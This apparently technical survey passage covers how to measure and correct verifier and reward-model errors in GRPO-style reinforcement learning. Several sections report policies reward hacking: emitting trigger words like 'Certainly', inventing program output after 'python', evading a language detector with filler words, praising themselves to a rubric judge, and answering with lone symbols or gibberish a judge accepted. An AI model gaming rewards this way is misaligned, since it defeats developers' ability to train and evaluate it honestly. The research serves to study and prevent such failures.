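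For a reward function, the two rates are more useful. If runs without a clear result count as errors, J is 0.39 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.53 for Claude Opus 5, the reverse of their order in the last column. GPT-5.6-sol's tests reject more incorrect patches than any other model's, but they also reject half of the correct ones.

Lu and colleagues labelled the patches by running each project's official tests, after removing tasks whose tests seemed weak or too specific. Some labels are still doubtful. In one task, a web server should accept several default network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6-sol's test doesn't, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. The problem report doesn't mention order, so it is unclear which is wrong, the official tests or GPT-5.6-sol's.

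## How is separation measured when the reward is a graded score?

Learned reward models, rubric judges and probability-based rewards all return a number. Rubric judges add up marks for a list of criteria, and probability-based rewards measure how much probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. The pass/fail measures don't apply directly to these scores, because a developer must first choose a threshold for accepting an output.

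### Pairwise accuracy and the ROC curve

Pairwise accuracy measures separation without a threshold. It is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect output, in which the correct output scores higher.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers every threshold at once. As the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, more outputs pass, and the curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at each step. With perfect separation, every correct output passes before any incorrect one does, and the area under the curve (AUC) is 1. Random scores give a diagonal line and an area of 0.5. The area also equals pairwise accuracy if each tie counts as half:

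AUC = P(correct output scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, AUC = (1 + J)/2, so a J of 0.85 corresponds to an AUC of 0.925. Some researchers count ties as errors when they calculate pairwise accuracy. This matters for a judge that scores outputs out of five, because many outputs get the same score.

### Two prompts without a common threshold

Suppose a reward model scores three outputs to each of two prompts. Three of the six outputs are correct.

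| Prompt | Correct? | Score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | +1.22 |
| A | yes | 0.8 | 0 |
| A | no | 0.7 | −1.22 |
| B | yes | 0.4 | +1.07 |
| B | no | 0.3 | +0.27 |
| B | no | 0.1 | −1.34 |

Within each prompt, every correct output scores above every incorrect one. Across both prompts, the correct output scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one correct and one incorrect output, for an AUC of 0.89. The exception is the incorrect output to A, which scores higher than the correct output to B.

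That one pair makes a perfect threshold impossible. A threshold of 0.75 accepts two of the three correct outputs and no incorrect ones. A threshold of 0.35 accepts all three correct outputs and one incorrect one. J is 0.67 in both cases, so the choice depends on which error does more harm and how common correct outputs are. If π is the share of outputs that are correct, b the benefit of accepting a correct output and c the harm of accepting an incorrect one, the best threshold maximises

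π × b × true-positive rate − (1 − π) × c × false-positive rate

Tao and colleagues tried two thresholds for AceMath-7B-RM. These are two points on one ROC curve and have almost the same J (0.45 and 0.44). But if one output in ten is correct, the low threshold accepts about 92 correct and 418 incorrect outputs per 1,000, while the high one accepts about 62 and 163. The developer should fix the threshold before the final test, as with any other rule.

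The area under the curve gives equal weight to regions that no developer would use, such as those where the threshold accepts half of all wrong outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy reachable with an imperfect verifier depends on the curve near a false-positive rate of zero, so it helps to also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%.

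GRPO needs no threshold, because it compares each score with the average for the same prompt. But it can still make the wrong update when every correct output to a prompt scores above every incorrect one, as the last column of the table shows. One correct output to A gets no reinforcement, and training makes an incorrect output to B more likely because it scored above the average for that prompt. To avoid this, the gap between correct and incorrect outputs must be large compared with the differences among correct outputs and among incorrect ones.

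### A rule, a model and a probability

In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) used the area under the curve to compare three kinds of reward. They wanted to train on general questions, whose free-text answers are hard to check with rules. Their own reward replaces the final answer in the policy's output with the reference answer, then averages the probabilities the policy assigns to the reference answer's tokens. The average should be high if the reasoning leads to the right answer.

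The score is an average of the token probabilities because multiplying them makes it too sensitive to a single unlikely token. For token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is 0.54 and the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 0.18. Raising the first probability to 0.05 increases the average only to 0.55, but it increases the geometric mean to 0.32.

A publicly released model wrote eight outputs for each prompt, and people judged whether each was correct. Yu and colleagues kept 50 mathematics prompts and 50 general prompts that had both correct and incorrect outputs. They ranked each output only against others for the same prompt, so the test measures the kind of separation that GRPO can use.

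| Reward | AUC, mathematics | AUC, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Probability reward | at least 2% above General-Verifier | at least 20% above General-Verifier |

The 20% gain implies an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.83 if it is relative, or 0.89 if it is in percentage points. Either way, the probability reward separated the general outputs much better than the others did. The rule's area of 0.61 corresponds to a Youden's J of 0.22, mainly because the rule missed correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Part of the probability reward's lead comes from its finer scale, which leaves almost no pairs tied, while a pass/fail verifier leaves many.

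The lead shrank in training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.1 on four general benchmarks after training with the probability reward and 54.7 with the rule.

*DAPO* filters out prompts whose sampled answers all pass or all fail. Applying that filter to the probability reward requires a threshold for correctness, and Yu and colleagues found it hard to set one that suits every prompt. They instead discarded prompts whose scores had a low standard deviation, adjusting the cut-off during training. Without this filter, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science questions, fell from 55.4% to 52.5%.

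### Right order, too little difference

A reward function can rank outputs perfectly and still give them nearly equal scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, the variance of the scores over the outputs that a given policy is likely to write to a given prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such outputs:

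Var(r) = ½ × E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

Their main theorem sets a lower limit on how long training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The limit is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The result holds however accurate the reward model is, because small differences between scores produce small updates.

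A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate model works because it gives one good output a far higher score than all the others. This proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible output, and both theorems assume exact updates rather than updates estimated from a few samples.

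Razin and colleagues then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. A large reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for true human preferences. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from a public dataset. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores to make a reward with the same ranking but little variance. The table shows four of these seven reward functions, all adjusted to the same scale.

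| Reward function | Reward variance | Pairwise accuracy, policy's outputs | Pairwise accuracy, dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on the dataset's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), even ArmoRM did worse than one of the less accurate models, although the less accurate models stopped helping sooner in longer runs.

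After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, and 0.94 with a simple average of the two. These correlations come from only a few reward functions, including the deliberately compressed one, which helps make the correlation for accuracy negative, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. In another experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

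The best reward model also differed between policies, because a reward model that gives widely spread scores to one policy's outputs may give nearly equal scores to another's. Variance therefore has to be measured on outputs from the policy that will be trained.

### Why GRPO changes the problem

These experiments mostly used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which cancels a uniform compression of the scores, such as the one from HERO's narrow reward ranges. For example, one reward function might score four outputs 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and another might score them 0.509, 0.508, 0.502 and 0.501. RLOO's advantages are 100 times smaller with the second function, but GRPO's are +1.13, +0.85, −0.85 and −1.13 with both.

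However, GRPO magnifies noise as well as real differences. If the second function is a judge whose score for the same output typically varies by 0.01 between runs, the advantages will be mostly random.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures the share of prompts whose rewards have any variance. That works for pass/fail rewards, where zero variance means that all outputs in the group passed or all failed. With a noisy graded judge, the share could be close to 100% even if every difference were meaningless. A more informative check is to score a sample of outputs several times and compare the variation between repeated scores of the same output with the standard deviation within a group. If the two are similar, the judge can't reliably separate those outputs, even if it is accurate on an easier test set.

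### A judge whose scores bunched near the top

*CogEvol* (2026) describes a case of this problem. The CogEvol models write slides and interactive web pages for teaching, and an image-reading judge model gives each page a mark out of five for each of six qualities. With the developers' earlier prompts, the judge gave very high marks to most pages from the larger starting model, Qwen3.8-27B. The developers rewrote the prompts to describe what each mark should mean.

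| | Earlier prompts | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean mark for scientific correctness | 4.88 | 3.54 |
| Pages with full marks for scientific correctness | 91% | 3% |
| Rank correlation with human ratings | 0.672 | 0.741 |

The first two rows cover 500 pages. If 91% of pages get full marks for scientific correctness and the marks are independent, all eight pages will get full marks in nearly half of all groups of eight (0.91⁸ is 0.47). The reward combines several marks, so ties in the total reward would be less common, but scientific correctness would contribute little to the comparison.

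The last row comes from 128 pages that the developers had rated by hand. This check matters because a judge can spread its marks out without getting better at telling good pages from bad. Lowering every mark by the same amount would have left the correlation unchanged, so the increase suggests that the new prompts help the judge discriminate. But the pages came from a weak model and a strong one answering eight prompts, so some of the correlation must come from telling the two models apart. That doesn't help when GRPO compares eight outputs from one model. The average correlation within each group of eight would be a better test.

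For slides, the developers also added a random amount of up to 0.03 to the advantages so that a group with identical scores would still produce an update, but this adds no information about which slide is better.

### RewardBench 2

Most published tests of reward models measure accuracy, not variance. In the original RewardBench (2024), a reward model chooses between two responses, a task now so easy that it no longer distinguishes the best models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists scores for eleven reward models, and eight are above 90. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also found that, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies when used for training.

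*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six parts, the model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from using three bad responses instead of one. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would put the good response first only 73% of the time if its three comparisons were independent (0.9³ = 0.729).

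The sixth part, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Prompt A in the earlier example would fail the second test, because its two correct outputs were as far apart in score as the weaker one was from the incorrect output.

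Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model, had the highest overall score in the paper, 84.1, but scored only 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

To test whether these scores predict usefulness, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the accuracy of its choices was 0.87. The correlation was much weaker when they used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Very low scores predicted poor results to some extent, but reward models with scores from about 50 to 68 all produced similarly good policies. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy were built from different base models, even if the reward model had a high score.

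Choosing the best of 16 outputs depends only on which one ranks first, so it makes sense that a ranking test predicts its results well. Reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between scores and on how the reward model scores outputs the policy hasn't written yet.

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used RewardBench 2 as a general test of judges that score with written criteria, but left out Ties because its judges pick a single best response. Ties is the only part of the benchmark that measures the size of the gaps between scores.

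Newer benchmarks are mostly specialised. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists versions for long documents and for images, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers research reports. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow one user's preferences when two responses are equally good overall. Its ranking of reward models correlated at only 0.26 with their ranking at choosing the best of several responses, and at 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. The two older benchmarks in the comparison had lower correlations, of 0.14 or below.

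### Scores that move with wording and layout

In a graded reward, a format error raises or lowers the score while the content stays the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models for this by applying 28 kinds of change to the original RewardBench. Some changes add spaces around punctuation or put quotation marks around the text. Others paraphrase the text, introduce typing errors or rename the variables in a program.

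One change exposed a flaw in the benchmark's mathematics questions, where every correct response puts the answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, apparently because it had learned to score boxed answers higher. The most accurate of the seven conventional reward models also no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 changes, so the top model on the unchanged test may not be the best.

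Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. The table shows average accuracy before and after the changes.

| Questions | Standard model | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Mathematics and programming | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The second model is slightly worse on the original text but better on the changed text. It is also robust to kinds of change that weren't in its training data.

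Even these results probably understate the effect on GRPO. Most of the changes apply equally to the good and the bad response, so both scores can shift without changing their order. Wu and colleagues found that some changes moved the scores drastically without much effect on accuracy. In a GRPO group, if one output uses bullet points and the others don't, a bonus for bullet points raises only that output's score.

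A developer can test for this by rewriting one output at a time, much as one rewrites short answers for a verifier, and calculating

sensitivity = average |score after − score before| / standard deviation within a group

If the scores in a group typically have a standard deviation of 0.05 and changing the layout moves a score by 0.1, the sensitivity is 2. Layout can then have more effect than content on which outputs training reinforces.

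No direct successor to *reWordBench* seems to have appeared in 2026, but newer work has measured the same weakness during training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy was trained with GRPO against a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. When the policy's outputs were rephrased, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known preference to a rubric judge to isolate its effect. The judge gave a bonus of 0.5 to outputs with a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed layout or praise of the output itself. When they trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with the ordinary judge but fell to 36.1 with the judge that rewarded self-praise.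 In two of the eight combinations of task and feature, the policy never learned to collect the bonus, possibly because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

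## What does each kind of error do to training?

A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else, such as the output's format or a particular word. Random errors mostly weaken the training signal because a policy can't learn to avoid or trigger them, but systematic errors can change what the policy learns.

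### How random errors weaken the signal

Rad and colleagues worked out how random errors affect GRPO. Suppose a fraction π of the outputs for a prompt are correct, and the verifier has a fixed true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR).

1. The verifier accepts a share q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR of all outputs.
2. Rewards are 0 or 1, so their mean is q and their standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
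3. A correct output earns TPR on average, so in a large group its average advantage is (TPR − q)/σ. An incorrect output's average advantage is (FPR − q)/σ.
4. Subtracting the second from the first cancels q and leaves (TPR − FPR)/σ, which is J/σ.

This gap measures how strongly training favours correct outputs over incorrect ones. The table shows it for a perfect verifier and for two verifiers whose MATH-500 error rates Gupta and Joshi report, assuming half the outputs are wrong.

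| Verifier | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | J | σ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| Rule-based checker | 10.4% | 0% | 0.896 | 0.497 | 1.80 |
| Language-model judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.502 | 0.492 | 1.02 |

To turn the gap into a speed of learning, Rad and colleagues reduce the policy to a choice between one correct and one incorrect output. A single adjustable number, the logit, sets the probability π of choosing the correct one. The average update to the logit is proportional to π(1 − π) × J/σ, and a small change in the logit changes π by π(1 − π) times as much. The probability of a correct output therefore changes at the rate

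η × (J/σ) × [π(1 − π)]²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so J alone sets the direction. The policy improves if J is above 0, stalls if it is 0 and gets worse if it is below 0. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, it learns at 90% of full speed with the rule-based checker and at 51% with the judge.

### Random errors in code training

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after two passes through the training set, averaged over five runs per setting. The model's accuracy before training was 12.8%.

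| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. But between the two settings with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite, since wrong outputs disappear faster when a verifier has no false negatives.

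The gap J/σ explains the difference better. At an accuracy of 12.8%, it is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, because σ is small when the verifier accepts few outputs. These figures assume large groups. With the groups of eight in this experiment, the verifier with only false negatives would leave 73% of groups with no accepted outputs, if every prompt had the average accuracy. Accounting for groups in which the verifier accepts all or none of the outputs reduces the gaps to 0.75 and 0.60, which fits the modest difference in the results. For a policy that is right 87.2% of the time, the two gaps swap values, so random false negatives would harm training more than random false positives.

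### Does longer training make up for the noise?

In this model, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. With a J of 0.5, training would take roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. The code experiments can't confirm this, because every run stopped at the same point in training, when the noisy runs were still behind.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this prediction on GSM8K with two small Qwen2.5 models, adding random errors and varying the number of outputs sampled per prompt. The loss of accuracy persisted even with much more computation. This doesn't refute the prediction, because sampling more outputs isn't the same as training for longer, but developers shouldn't count on more computation to recover the lost accuracy.

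The prediction also fails when training includes a KL penalty, a common term that penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random errors lower the accuracy at that point, however long training lasts.

### Systematic errors in an arithmetic verifier

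Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in an otherwise exact verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps each to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Without the planted errors, both models went from about 20% correct to about 90%.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Delay |
| Rejects correct outputs that contain `\[`, which opens a formula in LaTeX | Delay |
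| Rejects correct outputs in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within a fixed relative error | Plateau |
| Accepts any output that contains "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any output that contains "python" | Collapse |

The false negatives delayed learning but didn't prevent it, because the models could get around them. They stopped using `\[` and then learned arithmetic normally. When the verifier rejected English, the false-negative rate began near 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Models can only do this if the verifier accepts some form of correct answer. If it rejects every answer in a subject, the policy learns nothing from that subject.

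False positives did lasting damage to training. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every output then earned the reward, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising. A numerical tolerance that is too wide carries the same risk.

With the trigger word "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With the trigger word "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with the exact verifier.

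### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what usually accompanies the trigger. They define the conditional advantage of a trigger t as

C(t) = average of A\* over the outputs that contain t

where A\* is the advantage an output would get from a perfect verifier. Suppose two of four outputs are correct, so the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A word that appears only in the correct outputs has a conditional advantage of +1, and one that appears only in the wrong outputs has −1. A word that appears in one of each has 0.

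When the experiment was repeated with many three-token phrases as triggers, the outcome depended on the conditional advantage and on how common the phrase was before training.

| | Phrase goes with correct outputs | Phrase goes with wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Common at first | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare at first | Phrase spreads, then plateau | Phrase usually fades, with little effect |

A rare phrase that tends to appear in correct outputs becomes more common because training already reinforces those outputs. Once the phrase is common, the verifier accepts nearly every output. These are only tendencies, and a policy could collapse even when the verifier's initial false-positive rate was very low.

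### Why the average error rate did not predict the result

A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted errors only above the right answer or only below it. The changed verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but both models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided tolerance pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate every time.

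J can't be used to predict a collapse like the one with "python". If a verifier accepts every correct output, its J is 1 minus its false-positive rate. This can't be negative, so the formula for random errors never predicts a decline for this verifier.

For example, a group might have one correct output and three wrong ones, two of which contain "python". The verifier accepts the correct output and the two that contain "python". J is 1/3, and the average advantage is +0.58 for correct outputs and −0.19 for wrong ones, so training seems to favour correct outputs. But the update reinforces two outputs with invented program results and only one with real arithmetic, so the next group will probably contain more invented results. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats all wrong outputs alike.

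When an exact verifier was used every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using the verifier every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Forty per cent random flips

Some researchers conclude that RLVR tolerates a lot of noise. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 study in which Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. With 50% inverted, the model learned nothing, as expected when J is 0.

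Plesner and colleagues found similar tolerance in their code experiments. When they inverted the rewards of whole groups, Qwen3 8B's score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean result at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. It fell substantially at 40%. Because the test had only 90 problems, the true drop at 20% noise could be as large as 2.9 points.

If inversion reverses the sign of a group's advantages with probability p, an advantage of A becomes, on average, (1 − p) × A − p × A, or (1 − 2p) × A. With 20% noise, the average advantage keeps its sign and 60% of its size.

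Models differ greatly in how much reward error they tolerate. When Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, although J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues trained several models on MATH with 30% false positives and 40% false negatives. The noise lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by only 0.2 points but Qwen3-4B's by 27.4. These runs used a KL penalty but not clipping, which is a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. According to Gupta and Joshi, restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so some of the loss came from the training setup.

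### Wrong answers that the model already favours

Zhu and Kang (2026) conclude the opposite in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as references, after removing any that turned out to be right. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

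The two papers found similar losses but describe them differently. On MATH-500, inverting the reward on 40% of questions lowered the score by 3.8 points, and replacing half the reference answers lowered it by about 3 points. Lv and colleagues emphasise how much the model still improved, while Zhu and Kang emphasise how far it fell short of clean training.

At 50% noise, inverted rewards are worse than wrong references because they lower the average J further. Inverting the rewards gives a question a J of −1, which averages to 0 with a clean question's J of 1. With a wrong reference, the verifier rejects every correct output but also most of the wrong ones. If one in five wrong outputs matches the wrong reference, J for that question is −0.2, and the average with an equal number of clean questions is 0.4.

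Wrong references do harm differently, by rewarding a particular mistake that the policy already tends to make. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop of confirmation bias. They also object that random flips are a poor model of rule-based verifiers, which make the same mistake every time they see the same answer.

When every reference was wrong, J was at or below 0 on every question, yet the trained model beat the starting model on single attempts. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so the gain probably came from learning the format. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong references solved fewer problems than the starting model.

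Random rewards can also appear to work. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews the competing explanations. One is that the model's earlier training data included the test problems, and training with random rewards brought out memorised solutions. Another is that clipping favours outputs to which the model already assigns high probability. The gains were small or absent in Llama and OLMo2 models, so a rising score for a Qwen model on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a verifier works.

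### Precision or J?

Gupta and Joshi list an unresolved disagreement about what developers should aim for. They say Plesner and colleagues recommend favouring precision, even if the verifier then rejects more correct outputs, while Rad and colleagues recommend making J as large as possible.

The current version of the paper by Plesner and colleagues no longer supports the first recommendation. In their test of unequal error rates, one random decision inverted the rewards of all the correct outputs in a group, and another inverted those of all the incorrect ones. If a is the false-negative rate and b the false-positive rate, there are three possible results:

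- With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), neither inversion happens and the advantages are right.
- With probability ab, both happen and every advantage is reversed.
- Otherwise only one happens, every output gets the same reward and the group gives no signal.

Swapping a and b changes none of these probabilities, so the experiment can't show which error is worse. The average advantage is J times the clean advantage A, where J = 1 − a − b. If anything, this supports using J.

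Egashira and colleagues give the better argument for avoiding false positives. Their models learned to work around systematic false negatives but to exploit false positives. Even so, precision is a poor target by itself. A verifier that accepts 1% of correct outputs and no incorrect ones has perfect precision, but its J is 0.01 and most groups would give no signal. Precision also rises with the share of outputs that are correct.

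*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes a third approach for verifiers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances aren't. Training uses only the rejections, so a wrong output that the verifier accepts gets no direct reinforcement. The amount of training signal depends on the share of wrong outputs the verifier catches. Public tests for code caught 82% to 91%, while a model checking its own olympiad answers caught only 9% to 13%. The method would suit rule-based mathematics checkers poorly, because their rejections are often unreliable, though their acceptances are reliable.

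The evidence favours first making sure J is well above 0 on every type of prompt, then removing any false positives the policy could learn to trigger. If the remaining errors are random, J/σ gives a reasonable estimate of their effect on training, and precision adds little to it.

### Using measured error rates to correct training

If a developer knows both error rates, a formula can remove the average effect of random errors. El Mansouri and colleagues replace the verifier's reward r with

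corrected reward = (r − false-positive rate) / J

For the MATH-500 judge, an accepted output gets a corrected reward of (1 − 0.336)/0.502, or 1.32, and a rejected one gets −0.336/0.502, or −0.67. The judge accepts 83.8% of correct outputs, so their average reward is 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67, which is 1. The average for incorrect outputs is 0. As J approaches 0, the corrected rewards become very large and the updates very noisy.

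This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because the normalisation cancels any constant shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. They also use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation.

A 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues proposes this kind of correction and another that needs only the false-negative rate. One rate can be enough if each accepted output gets a weight equal to the false-negative rate and each rejected output gets that rate minus 1. For the rule-based checker, the weights are 0.104 and −0.896. A correct output's average weight is then 0.896 × 0.104 − 0.104 × 0.896, or 0, while an incorrect output's is −0.896. Training therefore makes incorrect outputs less likely and, on average, leaves correct ones alone. This correction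 also has to come after GRPO's normalisation.

### What the correction gains

Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based verifier's rejections to a small model. Correcting for this rate raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected certain formats, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

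El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training questions to measure error rates, using 747 correct answers and 747 deliberately corrupted ones. The correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2% with AceMath-7B-RM as the reward and Dr. GRPO as the algorithm. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the correction added only 0.1 to 1.5 points.

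These gains may not come from a cleaner signal. When all prompts share one pair of error rates, the corrected Dr. GRPO advantage is the original divided by J. Every update grows by the same factor, which is like raising the learning rate or weakening the KL penalty. Egashira and colleagues make the same point about Cai and colleagues' work. The larger updates could also explain why, in one test with added noise, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with the correction but 65.7% with clean rewards.

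The GRPO results are also noisy. El Mansouri and colleagues tried correcting the rewards without changing the standard deviation, which by their own argument should have no effect, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% in one comparison. The full correction gained less than 3 points over no correction, so chance could account for that gain.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that errors are random and that their rates are either the same on every prompt or known for each one. Wrong references break this assumption because they make the false-negative rate 100% on some questions while it is perhaps zero on others, so an average rate is wrong for both. When Zhu and Kang tested the method that needs only the false-negative rate on data with half the references wrong, it did about as well as ordinary GRPO. Gupta and Joshi note that it failed even with the true noise rates,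 and that nobody has tested either correction on false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a more general limit. The outputs and rewards a developer sees during training are not, in general, enough to tell which accepted outputs are wrong, or to guarantee fewer such errors without also losing correct outputs. Their remedy is to audit some outputs for correctness and add a correction based on the results. This makes accepted errors less likely and correct outputs more likely if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for the errors.

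## Does a good test result predict good training?

Experiments with planted errors show what a verifier's mistakes can do, but in practice verifiers make mistakes that nobody planted. Several teams have tested such verifiers on labelled outputs and then used them in training. Very poor test results seem to predict poor training. Among verifiers that test well, a higher score often improves training only slightly, and one verifier ruined a training run even though its test score had improved.

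### A more accurate verifier that failed

Huang and colleagues used a hybrid verifier in which a small model reviews the answers that math-verify rejects. They tried to improve the small model by fine-tuning it to reason more concisely. On labelled outputs that math-verify had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

During training, they compared the reward with a more trusted "oracle" reward. At each saved checkpoint, the policy answered 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the training data, and GPT-4o judged the answers. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward rose sharply near iteration 450, but the oracle reward did not. Benchmark accuracy fell and training collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening bracket, or with long gibberish, and the fine-tuned judge marked both as correct.

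The table compares the fine-tuned judge with the original and with general-verifier, another model trained to check answers. The last column is the average benchmark score at the best point of each run.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Lone symbols accepted | Gibberish accepted | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original small model | 68% | 49% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 58.3 |
| Fine-tuned version | 73% | 62% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 58.1 |
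| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 5.9% | 18.1% | 57.8 |

The runs' best scores are almost equal, although one run later collapsed. General-verifier was by far the most accurate on the labelled outputs, but the policy trained with it did no better than the others.

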